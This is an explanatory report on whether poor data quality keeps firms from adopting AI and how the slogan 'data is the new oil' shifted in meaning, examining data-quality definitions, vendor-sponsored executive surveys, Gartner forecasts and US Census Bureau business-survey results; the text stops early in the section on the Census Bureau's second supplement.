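# Data quality as a barrier to AI adoption, and the claim that data is the new oil

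## What is claimed about data quality, data volume and AI adoption

Data quality is how well data suit the use people make of them. A list of last year's addresses may be good enough for counting customers by region but not for sending them parcels. Database specialists studied the subject long before the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). It now concerns company boards too, because most of the AI that businesses use is trained on recorded examples, such as past sales, scanned invoices or photographs of faulty parts.

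Executives and journalists make two claims about such data. The quality claim is that poor data keep organisations from using AI, or from using more of it. TechRadar's *Poor data has become enterprise AI's weakest link*, an opinion piece from August 2026, is typical, and managers often give the same answer when pollsters ask about barriers, meaning their reasons for not using AI or not extending its use. The volume claim is that large amounts of data solve problems, so whoever has the most will do best. It is usually shortened to the slogan "data is the new oil". Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, put it bluntly at a conference: "Data is everything to A.I." (Fortune, 2020).

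The quality claim is about what organisations do, while the volume claim is about how well models perform. They are easy to confuse because both amount to "AI needs data". Testing the quality claim means finding out whether a firm with better records would go on to adopt AI, meaning use it in at least one business function. A researcher can test the volume claim by training the same model on more examples and measuring the result. The practical advice also differs, since the quality claim favours spending money on cleaning records and the volume claim favours spending it on collecting them. If quantity made up for errors, a large bank or retailer could hardly blame poor records for not adopting AI, because it has so many records.

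### Where a firm's data enter

A telephone company may want to know which customers are about to leave. Its staff collect records of past customers and label each one "left" or "stayed", which is the answer the model should learn to give. These labeled records are the training set. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs a record through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough of these steps, the formula fits the training set well.

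A good fit to the training examples proves little, since a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some labelled records, called the test set, out of training and measure the finished model on those. Many teams also keep a validation set for choosing between versions of a model before the final test. If the model gets 920 of 1,000 test records right, its accuracy is 92 percent. That figure is a fair forecast only if the test customers resemble future customers and the labels are correct. If 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, a flawless model would score 95 percent, and a worse model that had learned the same mistakes in training could score higher. Bad data can therefore make a model worse or make a poor model look good in testing.

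A firm's data also matter when it adapts a model that another company has already trained on a very large body of text or images. The firm continues the training on its own examples, perhaps a few thousand letters with the replies that its best staff wrote. This is called fine-tuning. It needs far fewer examples than training a model from scratch, so each mistake in them has a larger effect on the result.

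The remaining route involves no training. When an employee asks a question, a search program finds passages in the firm's files that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input with the question. The firm needs the current version of the right document, in a form that the search program can find and the model can read. An old price list will lead the model to give an old price, and the employee may see a colleague's salary if the salary file is badly protected.

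The complaint that "our data are not good enough for AI" can thus describe different problems. A lack of examples is a serious obstacle for an insurer that wants to train its own fraud detector. It hardly matters for a firm that wants a chatbot to answer questions from the staff handbook, but contradictory editions of the handbook would be a serious problem.

### What counts as quality

The standard definition of data quality comes from research on people who read reports and databases at work. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined it as data "fit for use by data consumers". To find out what fitness involved, they asked 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience to list attributes of good data, which produced 179. They then posted a questionnaire to 1,500 graduates of an American business school, asking them to rate 118 attributes from 1 (extremely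 important) to 9, and received 355 usable replies. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, reduced the list to 20 dimensions. Thirty more people sorted cards naming these dimensions into groups. Wang and Strong dropped five dimensions that the sorters could not place consistently and that had not rated highly, which left 15 in four groups.

| Group | Dimensions | A case from the same paper |
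|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic: the data are good in their own right | accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation | An investment firm's staff could not judge some data because nobody had told them the source |
| Contextual: the data suit the task | value-added, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount of data | A New York bank's credit-risk database was only 60 percent complete, so every user had to double-check it |
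| Representational: users can understand the data | interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation | Financial figures came without a currency, and without a note on whether they were in thousands or millions |
| Accessibility: the right people can get at the data | accessibility, access security | A manufacturer could not bring up all its sales to one customer, who had many customer numbers |

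"Accurate" and "correct" were rated highest, and were the only attributes with an average rating better than 2. The other groups matter because accurate data can still have many other faults. The managers of the investment firm in the table believed that their data were perfect, and the data may have been perfectly accurate. Whether a record is complete depends on what someone wants to do with it. Wang and Strong had first grouped completeness with accuracy, but of the 18 people who sorted the cards in the first round, twelve grouped it with relevance to the task and only four with accuracy.

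The entry most relevant to the volume claim is "appropriate amount of data". This definition treats quantity as part of quality, and the word "appropriate" allows for too much data as well as too little.

Three in four of the graduates in the study did not reply, and those who did were asked only about data that people would read and act on, not data for training models. The study's definition still applies to training data, because training a model is one way of using data. Its list of dimensions is less settled. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, report that researchers have since proposed more than 200. They use the definitions of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which accurate data correctly represent the true value, complete data have a value wherever one belongs, and consistent data are free from contradiction.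 Timely data become available soon enough after the event, while "currentness" means that data are of the right age; everyday speech uses "timeliness" for both.

Data-checking software does not use terms consistently either. In *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice*, Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris (2025) examined seven widely used open-source tools and found "completeness" applied both to counting a table's rows and to searching for empty cells. Two firms could therefore report the same level of completeness but mean different things.

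### Five faults in one small table

Suppose the telephone company, which sells all over Britain, starts its project with these invented records.

| Customer number | Name | Age | Town | Monthly bill | Status | Left within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Anna Weiss | 34 | Leeds | 42 | 2 | no |
| 1042 | Omar Haddad | 212 | Leeds | 31 | 2 | no |
| 1043 | Mary Jones | 58 | Leeds | | 7 | yes |
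| 1044 | Peter Clark | 45 | Leeds | 27 | 2 | no |
| 2310 | P. Clark | 45 | Leeds | 27 | 2 | no |
| 1045 | Ruth Adler | 61 | Leeds | 39 | 7 | yes |

The table lists Omar Haddad's age as 212, which is impossible. If he is 21, this typing error has raised the average age in the table from 44 to about 76. A computer can easily catch it with a range check, such as a rule that ages must lie between 18 and 110. But if Anna Weiss, listed as 34, were really 43, the range check would miss the error, and only comparing her listed age with an outside record would reveal it.

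Mary Jones's monthly bill is missing from the table. The other 41 of the 42 cells are filled, so the table is 97.6 percent complete by value. Five of the six records have no gaps, so it is 83 percent complete by record. Jung and colleagues list both measures among the ISO metrics, so a supplier can make its data look better by quoting completeness by value.

Suppose Peter Clark and P. Clark are the same man, who opened one account in a shop and another online. Each row is accurate, and a check for repeated customer numbers finds nothing. But the table now shows that two of six customers left (33 percent), when in fact two of five did (40 percent). If one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can also score well on the test by recognising a customer it has already seen.

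If every customer in a company's table lives in Leeds but the company also has customers elsewhere, the table is unrepresentative even though every cell is correct. Checking the cells won't reveal the fault, so someone has to compare the table with the company's customers as a whole. Fixing it requires records from outside Leeds, because even another million rows from Leeds would leave the other customers out.

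The status column is the worst of the five. Both customers with a 7 left, so a model will use 7 to predict that a customer will leave. If 7 stands for "complaint unresolved", it is a useful warning sign. If it stands for "account closed", the clerk entered it after the customer had gone, and the model will do very well in testing but be no help with current customers. The table alone doesn't show which meaning is right because it lacks metadata, the information that explains data, such as column descriptions, units, sources, dates and the meaning of codes. If that information is lost and nobody can recover the meaning, the data are unintelligible, however accurate they are.

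### Bias, and things nobody can explain

"Biased data" is a common complaint about AI, and the phrase covers at least three problems. A firm that trains a model to screen job applicants could have all of them. If its past applicants came mostly from a few universities, the cases are unrepresentative, and the model will be unreliable for everyone else. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. If the label "good employee" comes from managers who marked women down for the same work, the labels reflect that prejudice, and the model will reproduce it. And if the firm has no measure of good work and uses "stayed for two years" instead, it has chosen a poor target. Even if its records of who stayed are perfect, the model will select for people who stay, including those who stay because no other employer would hire them.

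These problems need different remedies. If the cases are unrepresentative, the firm needs records of the people left out, and if the labels are prejudiced, it needs new labels. If the target is poor, the firm needs to decide what it wants, which data cleaning cannot settle. Wang and Strong's dimensions only partly cover these problems. Objectivity is close to the problem of prejudiced labels, but representativeness is not a separate dimension. The EU's AI Act is more explicit. According to Jung and colleagues' summary, Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible.

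People also confuse unintelligible data with a model whose output nobody can explain. The status code is a fault in the records, and a retired clerk who remembers what 7 meant could quickly fix it. A large neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, may have billions of parameters, and even its developers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given answer. Training it on error-free, fully documented records would not solve that problem. A model can also be fully transparent but use unintelligible data. The rule "if status is 7, the customer will leave" is easy to follow, but it is useless to anyone who does not know what 7 means. A manager who tells a pollster that AI "lacks transparency" might mean either problem, and answers to a question that does not separate them will combine the two.

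### How a remark about refining became a remark about quantity

Clive Humby, a British mathematician, spent much of his career selling marketing advice based on analysis of shoppers' purchases. He and Edwina Dunn founded dunnhumby, which analysed purchases for the Clubcard, the loyalty scheme that the supermarket chain Tesco launched in 1995. In 2006 he gave a speech titled "Data is the new oil" to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers in the United States, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. His University of Sheffield profile, *Clive Humby*, explains the comparison by noting that both data and oil are refined and distilled and yield by-products.

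Michael Palmer, a vice president of the same association, explained the idea in a blog post that November. *Halo Data* (2023), a book on managing data, reprints the passage. Palmer compared data to crude oil: "It's valuable, but if unrefined it cannot really be used." Data must be broken down and analysed, he wrote, just as crude must be turned into petrol, plastic or chemicals. Later writers often present this explanation as part of Humby's slogan, though John Naughton's column in The Observer, *Big data*, distinguishes Humby's words from Palmer's.

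The first half of Palmer's sentence was always likely to be repeated more than the second. Crude oil has a price per barrel even before it is refined. A writer in The Japan Times (2013) called the slogan an "approved corporate cliche" and noted that "data" by then generally came with the adjective "big". Around the same time, Simon thought it necessary to tell readers, in a post on the analytics company SAS's blog titled *Is data the new oil?*, that the goal was "not to store as much data as possible".

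In 2017 The Economist put the comparison on its cover, which renewed the slogan's popularity. JPT's *Data Is Not the New Oil* quotes the headline, according to which the world's most valuable resource was no longer oil but data. The magazine was concerned about market power. According to the BBC's *Data is not the new oil*, published that year, it argued that firms such as Google and Facebook now held the position oil companies had held a century earlier, rich from a resource whose flow they controlled, and that competition regulators would have to respond. This version of the comparison emphasized control of the supply rather than refining.

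Nolin (2019), in *Data as oil, infrastructure or asset?*, studied metaphors for the value of data and found that the oil comparison had come to mean that owning data could bring great wealth. Nolin contrasted this with the metaphor of data as infrastructure, in which data have no value of their own and the profit belongs to whoever processes them. Humby's point about refining is closer to the infrastructure metaphor than to what his slogan now means.

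Accounts differ on how fast the meaning of "data is the new oil" changed. HuffPost UK's *Data Is The New Water* says the meaning "morphed" from refining to commercial value. The Drum's *Data isn't 'the new oil'* (2022) similarly blames sixteen years of repetition, after which many businesses treated data as something to amass. *Sorry, Data Is Not the New Oil* (2018), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, says people took the phrase from the start to mean that data had become the most valuable commodity in the economy. These are opinion pieces, and none tracks the phrase's use year by year, so the date of the change is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

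Asia Society's *Data Is the New Oil. And China Is the New Saudi Arabia* (October 2018) presented Lee on China's advantage in AI. In a talk in Singapore, reported by Asia House, he called China "the new OPEC", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and said, "There is no data like more data." His evidence was that China had ten times as many takeaway meals, 50 times as many mobile payments and 300 times as many shared bicycles as the United States. These ratios measure how much a country records, but not what the records are fit for. A log of bicycle hires should help a company decide where to put its bicycles, but it won't help a hospital that wants to read X-rays. Lee also said that if researchers learned to train AI with less data, it would be a huge breakthrough and would "neutralise China's advantage".

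## What chief information officers and data executives say in surveys

The evidence people usually quote for the claim that poor data quality holds back AI adoption comes from surveys of senior managers, mostly at large firms. Typically, a company that sells software for storing, checking or combining data pays a publisher, a university or a polling firm to survey a few hundred managers, then announces the results in a press release. The respondents include chief information officers (CIOs), who run an organisation's computer systems, and chief data officers (CDOs), who are responsible for its records.

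In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, MIT Technology Review Insights, the magazine's custom publishing arm, and the data-platform company Databricks surveyed 600 CIOs, CDOs and chief technology officers. According to the announcement, *CIOs say data management is critical for successful AI adoption* (2022), 72 percent said that problems with data management would jeopardise their future success with AI. Laurel Ruma, who directed custom content at Insights, made a weaker claim in the same announcement, that if companies fail to reach their AI goals, data issues are more likely than not to be the reason. A manager could agree with that and still expect to succeed. Ninety-four percent of the respondents said they were already using AI in their line of business, so bad data had not stopped them from adopting it.

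Two years later, MIT Technology Review Insights worked with Snowflake, another data-platform company, on *Data Strategies for AI Leaders* (2024). In that survey, 59 percent of executives cited governance (the rules on who may use data and who is responsible for it), security and privacy. Data quality and timeliness came second at 53 percent, and combining data from different systems came third at 48 percent.

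More recently, IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,700 senior data leaders. Informatica, a data-management company owned by Salesforce, based its release *New Global CDO Report Reveals Data Governance and AI Literacy as Key* (2026) on a poll of 600 data leaders. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, the magazine's commercial research unit, polled 231 of the magazine's readers for *Taming the Complexity of AI Data Readiness*, which the data-platform company Cloudera paid for. Early in 2026, Cloudera commissioned another, larger poll, which it published in *The Data Readiness Index 2026*. CIO Dive, a trade news site, covered a poll by Semarchy, which sells data-management software. Drexel University's business school, LeBow, runs a regular poll with Precisely, which sells software and data. The latest edition is *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026).

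| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review Insights, 2022 | 600 CIOs, CDOs and chief technology officers | Databricks: a data platform | Threats to future success with AI | 72% see one in data management |
| IBM, 2025 | 1,700 senior data leaders | Cloud software, AI and consulting | Whether their data can support new AI-enabled revenue streams | 26% are confident |
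| Informatica, 2026 | 600 data leaders | Data-management software | Barriers to moving AI projects from pilot to production | 57% call data reliability a key barrier |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 2026 | 231 readers involved in data decisions | Cloudera: a data platform | How ready their data are for AI | 7% say completely |
| Cloudera, 2026 | 1,270 IT leaders at firms with over 1,000 staff | A data platform | Most common reason for disappointing returns | 22% say data quality |
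| Semarchy, in CIO Dive | 1,050 business leaders | Data-management software | Whether they have met AI-related data quality problems | Nearly all have |
| Drexel LeBow and Precisely, 2026 | 505 data and analytics leaders | Precisely: data software and data sets | Challenges in aligning AI with business goals | 43% name data readiness |

### Readiness and barriers

Executives who say their data isn't ready for AI are giving an opinion about the state of the data, not a reason for holding back, and their firms can still use AI.

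IBM's 26 percent figure comes from a question about new revenue streams, meaning things the firm could sell because of AI. A company that uses AI only to sort its invoices could truthfully answer no, so the figure is easy to misquote as the share of executives who trust their data. And 84 percent of the same executives said their data products had already given them a significant competitive advantage.

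The 7 percent in the Harvard poll chose the top answer on the scale, that their data was completely ready for AI. Another 15 percent called their data almost completely ready, 51 percent somewhat ready, and 27 percent not very or not at all ready. A sponsor who wanted a more positive headline could have reported from the same answers that 73 percent of organisations have data at least somewhat ready for AI. Complete readiness is also a demanding standard, because records go out of date whenever a customer moves house.

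Informatica did ask about barriers, but only to moving from a pilot (a small trial) to production (everyday use). Data reliability was a key barrier for 57 percent of its respondents, yet 69 percent said their companies had built generative AI into their business practices, up from 48 percent a year earlier. Adoption rose quickly among firms that complained about their data. Their complaint supports the claim that poor data keeps companies from expanding their use of AI, but does little to show that it keeps them from using AI at all.

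These surveys are poorly suited to testing whether bad data keeps firms from adopting AI. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed only people whose organisations were at least considering AI. That excluded managers who had looked at their firm's records and given up on the idea, whose answers would be the best evidence for the claim. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, do survey firms that don't use AI, and get rather different answers.

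### The same problem at 73, 41 and 22 percent

Cloudera's two polls took place within five months of each other. In the first, 73 percent of respondents agreed that their organisation had found preparing data for AI challenging. When they picked the biggest challenges from a list, 41 percent chose data quality or bias, behind isolated and hard-to-combine data sources (56 percent) and the lack of a clear data strategy (44 percent).

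In the second poll, 22 percent of IT leaders named data quality as the most common reason that return on investment falls short. It was the most popular answer, ahead of cost overruns (16 percent) and weak integration into workflows (15 percent). But energy companies most often blamed costs, and healthcare, manufacturing and financial firms most often blamed weak integration. In the same poll, 84 percent of respondents were confident that their organisation's data were accurate, complete and aligned.

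Respondents who can choose several answers will tick "data quality" if it is any trouble at all. A question that allows only one answer is a better test of the claim about data quality, because respondents have to weigh it against everything else that went wrong. That kind of question gives the lowest figure.

Informatica's polls show a similar gap. In *CDO Insights 2025*, 43 percent picked "data issues" from a list of obstacles to getting generative AI into production, and the same share picked a lack of technical maturity. When the pollsters asked directly about data reliability, at least 56 percent called it a key barrier "or even the top barrier". In the 2026 poll, 57 percent called data reliability a key barrier and 91 percent considered it a barrier of any kind, so about a third must have thought it a minor one. CXO Insight ME, a trade site, reported the 91 percent figure. Informatica's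 blog post *CDO Insights 2026* (2026) reported the 57 percent figure but changed "key" barrier to "top" barrier.

Another of that poll's results changed more from one document to the next. The release reports that 65 percent of data leaders believe most or nearly all of their employees trust the data they use for AI. The blog post says that 65 percent of employees believe the data are solid, although Informatica had polled only data leaders. Informatica's download page, *Advancing GenAI Adoption*, says that the employees trust AI's outputs "even when data gaps remain".

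### How 64 percent became 38 percent

Drexel and Precisely's polls are a useful test case because the sponsors publish unusually full details of who answered. In Drexel LeBow and Precisely's *2025 Outlook* (2024), 64 percent of respondents named data quality as a top problem for data integrity, the sponsors' term for data that are accurate, consistent and supplied with context. In the next edition the share was 38 percent. The drop does not by itself show that firms cleaned up their records in a year and a half.

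The sponsors attribute many of the differences between the 2024 and 2025 results to a change in the people they polled. The 565 respondents in 2024 included many data managers, analysts and architects. Over half had no managerial role, and 53 percent worked at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. For the survey in the second half of 2025, the sponsors recruited 505 data and analytics leaders, all from companies with at least 1,000 employees or $250 million in revenue.

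This could account for the whole fall from 64 to 38 percent, even if no company's data improved. If seniority and company size were unrelated in the 2024 sample, leaders at large companies made up less than a quarter of it. If 38 percent of those leaders named data quality in 2024, matching the later rate, then a little over 70 percent of the other respondents must have named it to produce 64 percent overall, which is plausible.

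It is harder to say why leaders at large companies complain less. Analysts see the duplicate customer records and empty fields that their managers never open. Managers may also be reluctant to criticise something they are in charge of. Or large companies may have better data because they can pay for it. The sponsors' figures cannot separate these explanations, because the sponsors changed seniority and company size at the same time.

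The list of answers changed too. The 2024 questionnaire asked "What are your organization's top three data integrity challenges?", and the published chart shows eight answers, none of which is data integration (combining records from different systems). In 2025, 32 percent chose data integration. A manager whose sales and billing systems have conflicting customer records might have chosen "data quality" in 2024 and "data integration" in 2025.

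The later report makes the contrast look even larger by comparing the 87 percent of leaders who consider their data ready for AI with only 12 percent a year before. But the 12 percent counted only leaders who felt "very prepared", and another 42 percent had felt "somewhat prepared". The 87 percent combines both levels, so the fair comparison is with 54 percent. The trust figures have the same problem. The 33 percent in the earlier survey said they "completely" trusted their organisation's data, while the 67 percent a year later only had to rate their trust as high or very high.

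The headline findings also depend on which results the sponsors put first. The 2024 report names a lack of high-integrity data as the main difficulty in using AI. Yet when respondents assessed their readiness in seven areas, 60 percent rated themselves unprepared in staff skills, 54 percent in money, and 47 percent each in strategy and technical infrastructure. Data quality and accessibility came fifth, at 46 percent.

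In the later edition, data readiness narrowly leads the list of challenges at 43 percent, followed by technical infrastructure at 42, business strategy and skills at 41 each, and governance and organisational culture at 39 each. These figures add up to 245 percent, so respondents chose between two and three of the six challenges on average. Even in a random sample of 505 people, chance could move each figure by about four points either way, so the order could easily have been different. The report nonetheless describes the 43 percent as people who cite data readiness as the "most significant" barrier.

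### Bias, and data that nobody can interpret

Most surveys of this kind don't separate biased data from inaccurate data, although a firm can correct errors without removing bias. The Harvard poll offered "data quality/bias" as a single answer, so the 41 percent who chose it include both people who worry about misspelt names and people who worry about unfair hiring. The question about consequences also combines the two, with 52 percent putting "inaccurate/biased" AI results among their top three concerns.

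In a 2024 survey, Drexel LeBow and Precisely asked which data problems held back respondents' AI projects. The most common answer was the governance of data used for AI, chosen by 62 percent, while 52 percent chose the quality of data for training or use and 41 percent chose a lack of access to enough data to prevent bias. The answer about access assumes that bias comes from having too little data. That fits a company that has records only from Leeds and needs some from elsewhere, but more data would not correct bias caused by managers who rated women unfairly low or by a badly chosen prediction target.

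The surveys hardly cover data whose meaning can't be recovered. The later Drexel and Precisely poll had leaders rate their data on timeliness, accessibility, accuracy, consistency, fidelity, completeness, uniqueness and validity. Between 57 and 67 percent gave high or very high marks on each. None of these eight qualities covers whether anyone can understand the data, so a table with an unexplained status code could get full marks. Wang and Strong had made interpretability a separate dimension of data quality thirty years earlier.

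The surveys do measure data literacy, people's ability to read and use data. Three-quarters of Informatica's respondents thought that their employees needed more of it, and 41 percent of the IT leaders Cloudera surveyed named insufficient training and literacy as an obstacle to using data. Low data literacy is a different problem from missing documentation, though both leave an employee unable to interpret a column called "status". Training the employee helps only when somebody has written down what the column means.

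The evidence on whether firms know what their data mean comes from interviews by pollsters and the trade press. Teresa Tung, who leads the data practice at the consultancy Accenture, told Harvard Business Review Analytic Services that a firm that knows an item costs $10 also has to know whether those are American or Australian dollars, whether the price is per unit or in bulk, and when it applies. In Gartner's *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025), the analyst Roxane Edjlali observed that firms often do not document how they use their data and lack the metadata needed to judge whether the data are ready. These are plausible descriptions by people who see many firms, but they do not show how common the problem is.

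### What the sponsors gain

Nearly every sponsor in the table sells a product that addresses the problem its survey asked about. In a 2022 survey sponsored by Databricks, MIT Technology Review Insights reported that 68 percent of respondents considered a unified platform for data and AI crucial. Databricks sells such a platform. A survey for Precisely, which sells data on addresses and locations, found that 96 percent of organisations invest in location intelligence or in data from outside suppliers. A sponsor can get a helpful result without inventing anything, by choosing whom to poll, which answers to offer and which figure to put in the headline.

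In their joint report on their latest poll, of 505 leaders, Drexel and Precisely call the reason for disappointing returns on AI "simple": AI is only as good as the data behind it. *Addressing the AI Talent Gap* (Connelly, 2026), published on Drexel's own site, presents the same poll as evidence that a lack of talent is holding companies back. Drexel's business school trains data analysts, and its pages in the joint report invite companies to hire its students. The answers support both readings, since skills and data readiness were two points apart.

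*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) examines how publishers' financial interests affect surveys of which AI companies' models businesses buy. Two of the most cited surveys come from the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Costa compared them with payment records and other data, and concluded that some of the disagreement arose because the sources measured different things and that the rest matched what each publisher's investments would predict. Readers of those surveys can at least compare publishers with competing interests, but the sponsors of data surveys nearly all profit from the same answer, so averaging their results would not remove the bias.

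The 7 percent in the Harvard poll matches another 2026 figure, Accenture's finding that 7 percent of companies had the data capabilities to scale advanced AI, but the match is a coincidence because the two surveys measured different things. The Harvard poll recorded what 231 people thought of their own organisations, while Accenture surveyed executives at 2,000 companies and had its own analysts sort the companies by capability. The consultant Eric Brown compares the two figures in *AI Didn't Invent Your Data Problem* (2026) and points out that both sponsors sell data work.

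### Polls that blame goals and measurement

Other polls point to management. Between January and April, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22 percent of the organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or made it central to how they work. About 11 percent of respondents did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Gross (2026) reported the main lesson in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully*: companies do badly when they cannot tell whether a project is succeeding or when to shut it down. According to TechInformed, the best performers in the poll tracked their returns continuously and regularly stopped weak projects or moved the money elsewhere.

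In November, *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026, TechRadar) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This figure counts firms rather than projects, so it would include a large firm that dropped one experiment out of fifty. The headline is also odd because it gives unclear goals as the cause but better data as the remedy.

Even the data sellers' polls contain evidence for this explanation. In the latest Drexel LeBow and Precisely poll, only 31 percent of leaders had well-established measures that tied AI to business results such as revenue or costs. The other 69 percent measured technical performance instead, could not connect their measurements to business results, or had no formal measures. A smaller share, 43 percent, named data readiness as a challenge, though in answer to a different question.

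People working on a failing project also find it hard to tell bad data from unclear goals. If data quality means fitness for a use, a firm that has not decided on the use cannot say whether its data are good enough. Suppose a retailer buys an AI system "to understand customers better". Its staff will soon find gaps in the loyalty-card records, because some question about customers always needs a field that nobody collected. If surveyed a year later, the retailer may well say the project failed because of data quality, even though it never decided on a specific use for the data.

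### The forecast that 60 percent of projects would fail

The most repeated figure in this literature is Gartner's February 2025 forecast that by the end of 2026 organisations would abandon 60 percent of AI projects that lacked "AI-ready data". The announcement also cites a July 2024 poll of 1,203 data management leaders, in which 63 percent either lacked the right data practices for AI or were unsure whether they had them. The poll recorded how respondents rated their own practices at the time, so it could not show how many projects they would later abandon, and the announcement gives no calculation linking the two figures.

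The software company brightfin's page *Unlock AI Success* quotes a fuller wording of the forecast from a Gartner client report. In that wording, Gartner predicts that over 60 percent of AI projects at organisations without a suitable data practice will fail to meet business service-level agreements (the performance promised to users) and be abandoned. This version covers every AI project at such an organisation, including those with good data, while the shorter one covers only the projects without good data. In its own promotional text, brightfin warns that over 60 percent of AI projects "will fail without an AI-ready data foundation". *Your AI Initiatives Are Only as Strong as Your Data*, from the customer-data software company Amperity, has a similar line.

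Amperity also shortened an older forecast by Gartner (2024), which predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025, because of poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs or unclear business value. Amperity's version omits inadequate risk controls and escalating costs.

A 60 percent failure rate for AI projects with poor data is alarming only if projects normally fail much less often. Gartner (2022) reported that on average 54 percent of AI projects made it from pilot to production, so 46 percent did not. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a firm can abandon a project after it has gone into production. Still, if nearly half of all projects used to stop at the pilot stage, a rate of 60 percent among those with poor data would be only modestly higher. The forecast does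 not include a failure rate for projects with good data, so it cannot show how much difference the data make.

No one appears to have published a check of either forecast. The 30 percent forecast ran to the end of 2025, and the 60 percent forecast runs to the end of 2026. A proper check would grade the data of a sample of projects before anyone knew the outcomes, then count how many projects with good data and how many with bad data the firms later dropped. The grading would have to come first because Gartner defines readiness so strictly: "if the data has issues, then the data is not ready for AI". People who looked afterwards could find some data issue in almost any failed project, and classifying those projects as unready would make the forecast look right.

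### Why the polls still deserve some belief

Despite these faults, the respondents know things that outsiders cannot easily discover. A data chief knows that the customer database has three entries for the same person, or that a project waited for months while two departments argued over access. Their complaints are also more credible because complaining about bad data is slightly awkward for someone whose job is to keep it in order. But data chiefs can also benefit from complaining, since they usually run the data management budget, and 86 percent of Informatica's respondents said their companies would spend more on data management in 2026.

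In polls with different designs, magazine readers, IT leaders and data chiefs all commonly report data problems. Respondents to the 2024 Drexel and Precisely survey, a broader group that included many analysts, complained about data more than the leaders did. That counts against the idea that executives blame the data to cover for their own decisions. Gartner (2025), which sells advice rather than data software, also listed data availability and quality as top challenges in putting AI to use. When Cloudera made IT leaders choose a single reason for poor returns, they most often chose data quality.

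This agreement is good evidence that data problems are widespread among large firms already using AI. Estimating how much more AI those firms would use if their data were better would require comparing firms. The closest available comparison is another Gartner (2026) poll, of 353 data and AI leaders in late 2025. Organisations that reported successful AI projects invested up to four times as large a share of their revenue in "foundational areas" as those with poor outcomes. But those areas include staff and change management as well as data quality, so the fourfold figure does not isolate spending on data. It is also unclear whether the spending or the success came first, since a company whose first AI projects made money would find it easier to approve a larger data budget.

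## What official business surveys find

Executive polls mostly reach large firms that already use AI or are considering it. Statistical agencies also survey small businesses, such as hairdressers and builders, and ask firms that don't use AI why not. If poor data keeps many firms from adopting AI, it should show up in these answers.

The biggest such survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses represents all private employers outside farming. The Bureau splits the sample into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks. Since September 2023, it has asked businesses whether they use AI. It has also twice added a supplement, a longer set of questions including why businesses don't use AI.

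### American firms with no plans for AI

The Bureau ran the first supplement from December 2023 to February 2024. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, analysed the answers of about 164,500 businesses, roughly 16 percent of those contacted. Firms that did not expect to use AI in the next six months gave their reasons and could tick as many as they liked. The last column of the table comes from the second supplement, two years later, and has the six reasons that Smith reported for North Carolina in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*.

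| Reason for not planning to use AI | US firms, 2023–24 | US, weighted by employment | North Carolina firms, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not applicable to this business | 80.9% | 76.2% | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 7.3% | 8.8% | 22% |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 6.6% | 8.9% | 22% |
| AI is not mature enough | 6.1% | 8.1% | 13% |
| Other | 4.5% | 5.8% | |
| Too expensive | 4.1% | 4.6% | 7% |
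| Lack of skilled workforce | 2.9% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Worries about bias | 2.8% | 2.6% | |
| The business lacks the data it would need | 2.2% | 2.4% | |
| Legal or regulatory limits | 1.2% | 2.5% | |
| Earlier or current use disappointed | 0.9% | 0.5% | |

About 71 percent of American firms had no plans to use AI. Of these, 2.2 percent gave lack of data as a reason, making it the ninth most common of eleven reasons. They amount to about 1.6 percent of all American firms, and some of them gave other reasons as well.

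The true figure could be higher, because some firms that answered "not applicable" may have a data problem. Bonney and colleagues suspect that some firms chose that answer because they did not know what AI could do, and a dentist who keeps all his records on paper might choose it too. Leaving out every firm that called AI inapplicable gives an upper limit. That leaves 19.1 percent of the group. If all the firms that lacked data are in this remainder, they make up 11.5 percent of it. By the same arithmetic, up to 38 percent of the remaining firms lacked knowledge of AI and up to 35 percent worried about privacy.

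Weighting the results by employment counts a firm with 500 workers a hundred times as heavily as a firm with five. This raises the share that cites data only from 2.2 to 2.4 percent, but doubles the share that cites laws and regulations. Among firms that have ruled out AI, then, large ones are not much more likely than small ones to lack data.

Sampling error is tiny in a survey of this size. Non-response is a bigger worry, since five in six firms did not reply. The Bureau's weights correct for differences in size, sector and state, but they cannot correct for the bias that would arise if firms with no interest in AI were more or less likely to reply than other firms.

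### The second supplement

The second supplement ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supplement drew about 117,000 responses, at a response rate of around 10 percent.

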